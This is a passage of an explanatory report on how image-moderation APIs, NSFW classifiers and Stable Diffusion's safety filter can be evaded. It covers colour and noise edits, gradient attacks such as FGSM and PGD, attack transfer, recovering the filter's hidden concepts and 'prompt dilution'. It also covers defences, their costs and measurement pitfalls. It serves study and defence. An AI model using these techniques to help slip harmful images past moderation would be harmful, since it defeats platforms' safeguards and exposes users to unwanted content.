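OpenAI's service was much less stable on UnsafeBench than on LSPD. For example, channel swapping changed 16.90% of the verdicts on UnsafeBench but only 1.32% on LSPD. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to disguise, followed by sexual images, while violent images were the hardest for most similarity floors. These category results are available only as a chart that averages over all the edits tested.

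The differences may depend more on the images' starting scores than on how well the service handles each subject. For example, if the service flags images that score above 0.5 and an edit lowers every score by 0.1, a pornographic image that started at 0.98 would still be flagged, but a self-harm image that started at 0.55 would pass. LSPD consists of fairly uniform pornography, so most of its images probably started with high scores. The paper doesn't report the starting scores needed to check this explanation.

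The lower robustness of the Hateful Memes images may be real, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI's service recognises hateful memes. The service checks for hate only in text, and Alecci and colleagues submitted each meme as an image with no separate text. It must therefore have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The researchers chose this dataset because its harmful meaning often depends on the combination of caption and picture, and they treat the results as evidence about such content.

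### What counted as unsafe

Amazon's and Google's services don't return a yes-or-no verdict, so the researchers had to write their own rules for those two. They called an image unsafe if Amazon returned any label, or if Google gave a rating of "likely" or "very likely" to any of the categories they considered.

A real site would probably be more selective about which labels make an image unsafe. AWS's *detect-moderation-labels* gives the example of a customer who filters out nudity but allows suggestive images. According to AWS, Amazon's labels also cover alcohol, tobacco and gambling, so the "any label" rule could classify a photograph of a wine bottle as unsafe.

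This broad rule probably made little difference to the original verdicts on a collection of pornography. It matters more after the edit, because the attack succeeded only if Amazon returned no labels. If an edit changed "explicit nudity" to a milder label for suggestive content, the attempt counted as a failure, though a site that blocks only nudity would publish the picture. For such a site, the success rate of inversion could be higher than 43.97%, or lower if many of the original images had carried only mild labels. The paper doesn't break the results down by label.

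AWS states that the service leaves out labels with a confidence below 50% unless the customer chooses another minimum. A label therefore disappears whether its confidence drops from 51% to 49% or from 99% to 5%. By lowering its minimum slightly, a site could catch the edited picture in the first case but not the second, though it would also get some extra false alarms.

### Searching for the weakest edit that works

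In another test on the LSPD images, the researchers gradually increased the strength of each adjustable edit and recorded when OpenAI's verdict first changed. Gaussian noise changed the verdict on every image, and salt and pepper noise changed it on 99.56% of them. The two blurs changed it on 89.14% and 85.96%.

These numbers are much higher than the earlier ones mainly because this test set no minimum similarity between the edited image and the original. Some of the images that passed may have been unrecognisable, and those would not count as evasion. The test also allowed many attempts per image and counted a single safe verdict at any edit strength as a success.

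The paper reports that many verdicts changed at "low or moderate" strengths. For the two kinds of noise, the typical image passed at less than half of the maximum strength. But the researchers chose that maximum, so a "low" setting could still do a lot of damage to the picture. The similarity score at which each verdict first changed would have been more useful.

### Layered moderation and its cost

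Alecci and colleagues recommend that sites treat a moderation API as one layer among several. A site could combine it with other classifiers, undo likely edits before classifying an image, test the whole system regularly with altered images, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. They did not build or test such a system, so their paper does not show how well it would work.

The adverts from Tieba and Weibo provide some. The best single detector caught 39.7% of them, while all four together caught 64.4%. That is a substantial gain, but smaller than one might expect. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, the share of adverts that escaped all four would have been:

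69.9% × 64.5% × 60.3% × 71.5% = about 19%

The actual share was 35.6%, so the detectors tended to miss the same pictures. This makes adding a second or third service less useful.

Some edits are easy to undo. Inverting an image twice restores the original, so if a site submitted both each upload and its negative, the service would also check the original picture, which it had flagged. This would largely defeat inversion, even against Amazon. Channel swapping is similarly easy to undo, since three channels have only six possible orders. Noise and blur are harder to undo because they destroy information, and the filters from the 2019 study show that trying to repair the damage can make detection worse.

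Additional checks can cost money. OpenAI's service is free, but Amazon charges for each image. In 2019, Li and colleagues listed prices of $1 per 1,000 queries for AWS and $1.50 for Google. At those rates, a site with a million uploads would pay $2,500 to check every image with both services, or $5,000 if it also submitted each image's negative.

False alarms may be a bigger burden. Suppose a site receives a million harmless images, and two services each wrongly flag 1% of them, independently of each other. One service alone would flag 10,000. If the site holds back everything that either service flags, the number rises to 19,900. Reviewing the additional 9,900 images at ten seconds each would take 27.5 hours. Alecci and colleagues mention the extra computing and review but don't estimate either, and they have no figures on false alarms because they studied only images that the services had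 already flagged.

A site that wants to work out these costs must do most of the testing itself. OpenAI's information sheet for developers gives accuracy figures for text but not for images.

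## Attacks on standalone nudity and NSFW image classifiers

A site that doesn't want to send its users' pictures to an outside company can download an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a model that detects mainly nudity and pornography in images. An attacker can download the same model and use its weights to calculate which tiny change to each pixel will lower the NSFW score most.

### How the downloadable classifiers decide

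Early nudity filters measured what share of a picture's pixels were skin-coloured, so they had trouble with unusual lighting, different skin colours and people in bikinis (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). Later classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead.

Yahoo's open_nsfw gives the whole picture one score. It is a neural network trained first to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on a private set of NSFW images. The dating app Bumble has released a similar model called Private Detector. A single score doesn't show which part of the picture raised it. For example, if most of the nudes in the training data were lying on beds, the network may be responding partly to the bedding.

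NudeNet contains two models. One scores the whole image, and the other, a detector, marks explicit areas. A moderator can check the areas the detector marks, but it depends on explicit areas being visible. It could miss a sexual scene in which a sheet covers everyone, and it could flag a medical photograph. The tests below used only the whole-image model, so their results don't apply to the detector.

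The dataset publisher LAION built its NSFW detector on top of CLIP. The detector computes an image's CLIP embedding and passes it to a small four-layer network, which LAION trained on 240,000 images. This produces a good classifier with little training because CLIP has already learned to recognise most of what appears in photographs. But the small network receives only the embedding, so any change to the image that moves the embedding far enough will also change the classification. Q16, another popular classifier, compares the embedding with two stored embeddings that represent morally positive and morally negative images. It covers violence and other disturbing material but not sexual content.

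Vision-language models such as LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V answer written instructions about an image, and their answers depend on how the instruction is worded. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on labeling images as safe or unsafe and reported an F1 score of 0.61. Adding definitions of unsafe content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. Classifying 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost $20.

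The UnsafeBench dataset, which Alecci and colleagues later used to test OpenAI's service, has about 10,000 images from the web and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content.

| Classifier | Design | Images from the web | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | whole-image score | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LAION's detector | small network on CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
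| MultiHeaded | five small classifiers on CLIP | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | vision-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Training data seems to matter at least as much as a classifier's design. LAION's detector and MultiHeaded both use CLIP, but LAION trained its detector on web images, while MultiHeaded was trained on 800 AI-generated ones. Each did better on the kind of image it was trained on.

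### Using the gradient to choose a change

An attacker who can see a classifier's weights usually sets a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. Qu and colleagues set it at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Viewers will rarely notice such a change, so the harmful content almost always stays recognisable. The blur and noise that researchers have used against hosted services may make that content unrecognisable.

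The attack also needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, called the loss. For an unsafe image, a common choice is:

loss = −ln(score)

The loss is near 0 when the score is near 1, and it rises as the score falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The gradient is a list of how steeply the loss rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter.

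Take an invented classifier for pictures with only two pixels:

total = 10 × pixel 1 − 8 × pixel 2 − 1.7

The classifier converts the total t into a score with 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ), as in the earlier logistic regression example, and flags anything above 0.5. An unsafe picture with pixel values of 0.50 and 0.40 has a total of 0.10 and a score of 0.525, so the classifier flags it.

For this kind of classifier, the slope for each pixel is −(1 − score) × weight. That gives −4.75 for the first pixel and +3.80 for the second, so darkening the first and brightening the second will raise the loss. The simplest attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

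new pixel = old pixel + ε × sign of the slope

| Picture | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total | Score | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.644 | unsafe |
| Altered | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.480 | 0.734 | safe |

There are four ways to move both pixels by 0.01, and the other three leave the picture above the threshold, so a random choice succeeds one time in four. Random changes work much less well in larger pictures. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if every weight is the same size, an attack that follows the gradient adds up 150,528 small changes to the score, all in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of values. The attack therefore moves the score about 388 times (√150,528) as far as random noise of the same size typically does.

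Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit.

### UnsafeBench's robustness test

Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and two vision-language models. They left out GPT-4V because its weights are not public. For each model they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, and they repeated the draw three times. They then altered the images in four ways within the same limit of 0.01:

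- random Gaussian noise
- FGSM, the one-step attack from the example above
- PGD, which takes up to 100 steps
- DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the classifier's threshold

Robust accuracy is the share of altered images that the model still classified correctly. The table gives results for web images, and its last column gives the average for AI-generated images. It leaves out the fifth conventional classifier, Stable Diffusion's own filter, whose results were similar.

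| Model | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average | Average, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 | 0.408 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.444 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.634 |
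| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.666 |

The reported average robustness of conventional classifiers ranges from 0.299 to 0.507 on web images and from 0.290 to 0.444 on AI-generated ones. These averages greatly overstate robustness because they include random noise, which isn't an attack and fooled almost nothing. They also weight all four methods equally, while an attacker would pick the best one. Against PGD, no conventional classifier kept more than 0.3% of its correct verdicts on either kind of image.

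Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on CLIP are more robust than NudeNet, which was trained from scratch. Their results support this for the one-step attack, but the difference disappears with PGD.

LLaVA and InstructBLIP did much better, although DeepFool still overturned 54% and 84% of their verdicts on web images. Some of their advantage may come from the difficulty of the attack. Instead of pushing a score across a threshold, the attack had to steer the model towards a different written answer, which a separate language model then classified as safe or unsafe. LLaVA's robust accuracy was 0.784 after one step of PGD and still 0.712 after a hundred, which suggests that the attack was not working well. LLaVA also reads images through CLIP, which is easy to attack directly. An attack designed for these models would probably be more effective.

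The same doubt applies to PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that the researchers fine-tuned on their own dataset. Its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on UnsafeBench test images and 0.912 on a separate set of AI-generated ones. The training included no altered images, so it isn't clear why the model would have become so hard to attack.

Most models were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with images from the web. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers were less confident about the AI-generated ones, so a smaller change to the image was enough to alter the classification. In the two-pixel example, a picture with a total of 3.00 would have kept its classification, because the attack could lower the total only to 2.82.

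These figures differ slightly from attack success rates as defined earlier, because they use images drawn from all those correctly classified and combine unsafe images that became "safe" with safe ones that became "unsafe". The distinction hardly matters for conventional classifiers under PGD, since the attack changed the classification of almost every image.

### Whether an attack carries over to another classifier

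Few people who want to evade Google's or Amazon's image service have its weights. They can instead alter a picture until it fools a public classifier and then send it to the service, but this works only if both models respond to the change in the same way.

The alteration in the two-pixel example darkened the first pixel by 0.01 and brightened the second by 0.01. Suppose someone tries it on two other classifiers:

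| Classifier | Weight of pixel 1 | Weight of pixel 2 | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one attacked | 10 | −8 | −0.18 |
| A similar one | 6 | −2 | −0.08 |
| A different one | 3 | 7 | +0.04 |

Because the second classifier's weights have the same signs as the first's, the alteration also lowers its unsafe score, but by less. It raises the third classifier's score. Two models are more likely to agree if they were trained on similar pictures or share an encoder, the part that turns an image into an embedding. A hosted service may also resize or compress each upload, which can erase changes of two or three brightness steps.

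Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested a case in which the models share an encoder. LAION's detector flagged 99.6% of unaltered unsafe images. When the researchers attacked it using only the public CLIP encoder, assuming no knowledge of the small network on top, it flagged 28.2%. When they used the whole model, it flagged none. Keeping the last few layers secret therefore gives some protection, but not much if the encoder is public. The test limited changes to 8 of 255 brightness steps, about three times the limit in UnsafeBench.

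Evading a hosted service this way should be harder, since an outsider usually doesn't know which encoder it uses. Neither Croce's team nor Qu's tested altered images on a hosted service, so their results don't show how often such an attack would work. Some of the comments TextBugger altered to fool the researchers' own models also fooled Perspective, but the success rate for images could easily be different.

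### A version of CLIP that resists small changes

Croce and colleagues also tested a defence. They used a form of adversarial training called FARE, which starts with an ordinary CLIP encoder and adjusts it on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, a program looks for the small alteration that moves the embedding furthest from where the original encoder put the unaltered version. Training then reduces that distance:

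loss = largest possible value of (distance between the original embedding and the new embedding of the altered photograph)²

Suppose the original encoder gives a photograph the embedding (3, 4), and altering the photograph changes the embedding to (−4, 3). The squared distance between them is 7² + 1² = 50. Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the altered photograph's embedding is close to (3, 4). The method needs no labels, and because the new encoder's embeddings stay close to the original's, it can replace the old encoder in existing software.

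Researchers built an NSFW image detector from 500 neutral pictures, 500 pornographic ones and 500 suggestive ones that serve as a buffer between the two. The detector gives each new image the label of the stored picture with the most similar embedding. The attack moved an image's embedding towards those of images with the opposite label.

| Result | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe images labelled safe, unaltered | 89.4% | 88.6% |
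| Safe images labelled safe, after attack | 1.0% | 50.6% |
| Unsafe images labelled unsafe, unaltered | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Unsafe images labelled unsafe, after attack | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe images labelled safe, after attack | 89.0% | 18.6% |

The bottom row is the closest to evasion. Robust CLIP put the remaining 6.4% of attacked unsafe images in its buffer group, so a site that also held back suggestive pictures would have caught 81.4% of them.

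On this task, the training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The clearest drawback was that the share of safe images labelled pornographic rose from 4.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell more on other tasks, from 71.8% to 62.6% at recognising objects in ImageNet and from 71.6% to 60.2% on average across 13 other image collections. A site that uses one encoder for several jobs would have to weigh that loss against the better protection.

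The 75.0% figure would probably be lower if the attacker had the 1,500 stored pictures as well as the encoder's weights. LAION's detector fell from 28.2% to zero once the attacker had the part that had been missing. The training also covers only small changes to each pixel. Inverting an image's colours changes most pixels by much more than 8 steps, and the study doesn't test such edits on NSFW images.

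Croce and colleagues then combined the two detectors and rejected any image that either one flagged as unsafe. For this comparison they dropped the suggestive images, which made the task easier.

| Detector | Safe images passed, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
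| Both | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The combination wrongly rejected 10.4% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. The researchers argue that this is acceptable when cleaning a training dataset, where losing some safe images does little harm. It would be much less acceptable on a photo-sharing site, where 10,400 of every 100,000 safe uploads would be removed or need review.

### Paintings, grids and nudes in art

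NSFW classifiers also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Qu and colleagues examined the unsafe images that three of them had missed and found that many of the AI-generated ones looked like paintings or were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, they took photographs that the classifiers had caught, made increasingly painterly versions of them, and rearranged them in grids of 4, 9 and 16 tiles. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally got worse as the painterly style grew stronger or the number of tiles rose.

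The results for grids suggest that small subjects are harder to detect. If an encoder reads an image at 224 × 224 pixels, each tile in a grid of 16 gets only 56 × 56. However, the experiment used only 17 originals and didn't test small figures in ordinary photographs. Poor image quality is a less convincing explanation. The AI-generated images were noisier on average, but the slight random noise in the robustness test changed almost none of the classifications.

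Riccio and colleagues studied the opposite mistake. They obtained 143 contemporary artworks showing nudity that Instagram, Facebook and other platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. They also collected 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

| Classifier | Removed artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
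| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| Yahoo's model | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Bumble's Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Bumble's model flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems to be less likely to flag nudity in general. The three models agreed on only 60 of the 143 removed works, flagging 5 and passing 55. For the other 83, the result depended on which classifier a site used. NudeNet and Bumble's model also flagged WikiArt nudes of women more often than those of men (8.3% against 5.5% for NudeNet, and 7.7% against 4.5% for Bumble's model).

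The 143 works are not typical of art in general, because platforms had already acted against every one of them. The false positive rates also depend on the researchers' decision to treat all artistic nudity as safe. On a site that bans all nudity, many of these flags would be correct.

Qu and colleagues, by contrast, counted nudes as sexual content even in paintings, while acknowledging that this is debatable. Passing a painted nude is therefore an error in UnsafeBench but correct in the art study. No classifier can satisfy both tests, so a site has to decide first what it wants to allow.

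Riccio and colleagues tried to teach the three classifiers to distinguish artistic nudity from pornography by training them further on WikiArt nudes and pornographic images. The models then correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two collections. However, each passed only about 60% of the removed works, and Bumble's model had passed 78.5% of them before the training. Most of the removed works are photographs or look like photographs, so learning to recognise brushstrokes would not help a model much in classifying them.

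Comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with phrases for artistic nudity and for pornography worked better, passing 84.7% of the removed works and flagging 82.8% of the pornography. The method beat Bumble's model on both measures, so it was not simply more lenient, but it missed about four times as much pornography as NudeNet did.

### When researchers use these classifiers to measure safety

Researchers often use the same classifiers to measure how many unsafe pictures an image generator produces and whether a new safety method reduces that number. According to Qu and colleagues, they commonly count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. This combination had an F1 score of 0.665 on the types of content the two classifiers cover.

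A classifier that misses some images can still support a fair comparison if it misses the same share each time. The trouble starts when a safety method changes what the pictures look like. The measured rate depends on three things:

measured rate = true rate × share of unsafe images caught + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose 20% of a generator's images are explicit, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured rate of explicit images is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. A new safety method then makes the images more painterly but no less explicit, and the classifier catches only 60% of the explicit ones. The measured rate drops to 16%. A paper could report that the method removed more than a quarter of the unsafe images, even though 20% of the generator's images are still explicit.

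Conversely, a generator that switches from painterly nudes to photographic ones may appear less safe only because the classifier detects photographic nudes more reliably.

The problem is most extreme when researchers use the same classifier to filter images and to score the results. If they remove every image NudeNet flags and then score the rest with NudeNet, the measured rate of explicit images will be zero, however many remain. Using Perspective both to label and to grade caused a similar problem for text.

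Two papers that both report a "NudeNet score" may not have measured the same thing. Qu and colleagues describe NudeNet's classifier as based on the Xception network design, while Riccio and colleagues describe it as based on ResNet50, so the two teams may have used different versions.

Researchers can correct the estimate if they label a random sample of the new pictures by hand and measure how the classifier does on them:

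true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (share of unsafe images caught − false positive rate)

In the example, (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) gives 20%, the true figure. The sample must come from the pictures under study, because using the 90% from before the change instead of 60% would give 13%. The labels will also be imperfect. When Qu's team labelled UnsafeBench, agreement between the researchers was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

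## The Stable Diffusion safety filter and its reverse engineering

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter also relies on CLIP, but without a trained network on top. By October 2022, less than two months after the model's public release, Rando and colleagues had decoded nearly all of the 17 forbidden concepts, which the developers had published only as numbers.

Stability AI announced a limited release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022, followed by a public release 12 days later. The developers added the safety filter three days before the public release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as a classifier that removes images that "may not be desired by the model user", but doesn't explain how it works, so Rando and colleagues had to deduce that from the code.

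### How the filter decides

Once Stable Diffusion has finished a picture, the filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding with the 17 stored ones. Each embedding has 768 numbers, and the developers had made the stored ones by running words or short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code, which replaces a picture with a black rectangle according to this rule:

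block the picture if, for any concept, similarity − threshold + adjustment > 0

The adjustment is normally zero, though the filter applies slightly stricter thresholds to images that seem to show children. According to a comment in the code, a higher adjustment makes the filter stricter but also more likely to block harmless images.

The 17 thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. They are low because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a piece of text a similarity anywhere near 1, even if the text describes the picture well. Here are invented results for three of the concepts:

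| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.19 | +0.01 |

The filter blocks this picture because of concept C. If the similarity to C were 0.18, the picture would pass despite being close to all three thresholds, because the filter checks each concept separately and does not combine the similarity scores.

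The user sees the black rectangle and a general warning about possible NSFW content. The code records each matched concept's position in the list, but not its name.

### Recovering the hidden phrases

Websites face a similar problem with passwords. A well-designed site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can still try a dictionary attack by hashing a long list of likely passwords and looking for matches.

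The filter's stored embeddings work like hashes of short phrases, and Rando and colleagues attacked them as one would attack hashes. They first needed the exact version of CLIP that the developers had used, which was undocumented. They found it mentioned in proposed changes to the code, and OpenAI had already released it publicly. They then compiled a word list from the 10,000 most common English words, published lists of swear words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit communities.

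A toy version with two-number embeddings shows the principle. Suppose the hidden embedding is (0.6, 0.8):

| Candidate word | Embedding | Similarity to the hidden embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "castle" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| "beach" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| "swimsuit" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

A similarity of 1 means the candidate is the hidden word. If each embedding had only two numbers, another word might match by coincidence, but with 768 that is extremely unlikely.

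CLIP is much easier to attack than a proper hash function because a wrong guess can still be informative. Two passwords that differ by one letter have unrelated hashes, whereas "beach" and "swimsuit" have similar embeddings. This helped Rando and colleagues guess the concepts longer than one word. Embedding the list took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar, but at that speed, trying every pair of words from a list of 10,000 would take about a week. They instead recorded the ten best single words for each unsolved concept and guessed the phrase from those.

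They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored embeddings. After they released the paper, someone told them that LAION, which also published the NSFW detector discussed earlier, had the list in plain text in one of its repositories. The list confirmed the 15 matches and showed that each of the other two guesses was one word off. Nothing in the repository identified the list as Stable Diffusion's, and the developers had not pointed to it when a user asked them what the concepts were.

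### Seventeen sexual concepts

All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity. None covered violence or gore, and the filter had blocked no violent pictures in the researchers' tests. It also passed other disturbing nonsexual scenes.

The filter did not check for violence, so a violent picture that passes it hasn't evaded anything. OpenAI's moderation API similarly doesn't check images for hate, but OpenAI documents that gap. As Boykis quotes it, Stable Diffusion's model card (the page that describes a model and its intended use) listed "representations of egregious violence and gore" among the model's misuses. A developer who read this and saw that the software included a safety filter could easily have assumed that the filter covered gore.

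Rando and colleagues also noted that Stable Diffusion did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's image generator DALL·E prohibited at the time. A list of sexual words could not have enforced such a restriction.

### Dilution

The researchers also found a method, which they called "prompt dilution", that got past the filter and didn't require knowing the list. Sexual images got through more often if the request also described non-sexual surroundings. One such request produced explicit images that passed about half the time.

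It works because cosine similarity depends on the whole embedding. Suppose a picture's embedding has a part of length a that points in the direction of a forbidden concept, and unrelated detail adds a part of length b at right angles to it. The formula for cosine similarity then gives:

similarity = a ÷ √(a² + b²)

| Unrelated part b | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| half of a | 0.89 |
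| equal to a | 0.71 |
| twice a | 0.45 |
| three times a | 0.32 |

The forbidden part has the same length in every row, so the picture contains as much of the concept in the last row as in the first. Adding friendly words to hateful comments had a similar effect in 2018, but here the extra detail only makes the forbidden part a smaller share of the total and doesn't count as evidence of harmlessness.

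This example simplifies how CLIP works. CLIP computes one embedding from the whole picture, and the contributions of a person and a background don't simply add up and aren't exactly perpendicular. Real similarities also start much closer to the threshold than in this example. A picture that scores 0.24 against a threshold of 0.19 has to lose only about a fifth of its similarity to pass the filter.

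Rando and colleagues show convincingly that dilution can work, but their evidence is weak on how often it does. They don't say how many pictures the "half" is based on, and they chose their examples by hand. The "half" also isn't an attack success rate as defined earlier, because a new request produces a new picture and there is no original verdict to compare it with.

The paper suggests several remedies but tests none of them. The filter could divide each picture into parts and check each part separately, much as Yuan and colleagues examined each person in an advert individually. That should help, but it would add false positives, as combining several moderation services does. With ten parts per picture and a 1% false positive rate per part, the filter could block up to 10% of harmless pictures. Developers could also fine-tune CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or check the user's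 prompt as well as the picture, as DALL·E did.

### Harmless pictures that the filter blocked

The filter also blocked images it should have allowed. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit at a pool, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they made the same request for Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man and an unnamed woman. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to the stored concept "nsfw". Some of the blocked images were also close to "uncensored" and "18+".

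With only 15 attempts, the true rate for that request could plausibly be from about 27% to 79%, but the difference from the other four subjects is hard to explain by chance.

The choice of concepts may explain some of the filter's unexpected matches. "Uncensored" and "18+" are labels that don't describe any particular visual content. CLIP learned from web captions, so it may associate these labels with whatever tends to appear near them. A concept such as "naked" should produce fewer unexpected matches, although the filter matched some abstract images to "nude".

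Other users had similar trouble. Boykis got a black rectangle when she wanted a picture of dolphins for a blog post. The thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, on a forum for machine-learning students, describes the filter flagging a picture of a toy cat flying a plane.

In these anecdotes, nobody measured how often the filter blocks harmless pictures in general. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, declined to use it to classify images in an experiment because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding pictures that might be inappropriate. That seems reasonable, because a user whose harmless picture is blacked out can try again, whereas false positives in an experiment distort the result. Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, still used the filter alongside NudeNet to count NSFW images.

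### Whether to hide the list

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. A maintainer also accepted a description of the filter that natolambert proposed for the model card in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which says the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter."

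In a comment under natolambert's proposal, another user asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detected besides nudity. The user had assumed it detected something else, a misunderstanding that secrecy makes more likely.

Rando and colleagues accept the first reason as valid but think the disadvantages outweigh it. A warning and a link would have kept users from stumbling on the list while letting anyone who needed it read it.

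The second reason is weaker. The hidden words were recovered quickly once somebody tried, and dilution didn't require knowing them. People who had Stable Diffusion on their own computers also didn't need to decode the filter, since they could run the model without it.

Secrecy mostly hurt developers who wanted to use the filter properly. Someone building a greeting-card website, for example, might have needed a second filter for gore. Without documentation, they could only find out by generating gory pictures and seeing whether the filter blocked them. Rando and colleagues also worried about censorship, because the same design could hide political concepts as easily as sexual ones. They made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without listing what it blocked.

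Their main argument comes from cryptography, where a system is supposed to remain secure even if everyone knows how it works. This principle doesn't transfer perfectly to moderation classifiers. An encryption method can be public because its users keep a key secret and can change it if it leaks, but a classifier has nothing like a key. An attacker who has its weights can fool it almost every time, as the tests on downloadable NSFW classifiers showed. A company that runs its filter on its own servers therefore has a reasonable case for keeping the weights and thresholds secret.

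A company that releases a filter has much less reason to hide which kinds of content it covers than how it detects them. An attacker could learn most of this from a few test pictures, and honest developers need to know if a filter looks for nudity but not violence. Stable Diffusion's developers withheld this information even though they had already published the embeddings and thresholds, which are more useful to attackers.

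Rando and colleagues' other recommendations included a public record of each filter's known failures and a contact address for people who find new ones. They thought removing sexual images from the training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter, though they did not test this. When told of the findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

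The documentation hardly improved afterwards. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is by CompVis, the Munich research group that shared the filter. In June 2026 it identified the version of CLIP, which Rando and colleagues had to search for in 2022. But it still had "More information needed" under training data, evaluation and results, and it didn't list the concepts or mention that they were all sexual.

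### A filter on the user's own computer

Users need to evade the filter only when it is running. Stability AI turned it on by default in 2022 and said its settings "can be readily adjusted". The trade publication ActuIA reported that users could also disable it. According to Boykis, the filter came with Hugging Face's Diffusers software library but was absent when people downloaded the original model and ran it directly.

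The owner of the flying toy cat disabled the filter on his own computer after it flagged the picture. Switching off a filter is not an evasion attack, because it doesn't involve fooling the classifier. People who make pictures at home don't need an attack, since they can switch the filter off. The filter's weaknesses matter when someone else runs the software and keeps the filter on, as on a website that takes requests from the public.

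False positives therefore do more harm when the filter runs on a home computer than when it runs on a website. A website's users can't remove a filter that blocks pictures of dolphins, but people at home can, and then it no longer blocks anything.

Stability AI describes the filter's targets as images that the user might not want, and that description fits this kind of filter well. The filter can spare users unpleasant surprises if they want it to, but it can't protect anyone else from a user who doesn't want filtering.

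The issue has grown as open models have become better and easier to run. The 2026 model Qwen Image 2.1 runs on older consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 3090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Black Forest Labs (2025) released its FLUX.2 models in November 2025, and one version has downloadable weights. Ideogram 4.0, released in June 2026, can also run on the user's own hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*.

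### How newer image models document their filters

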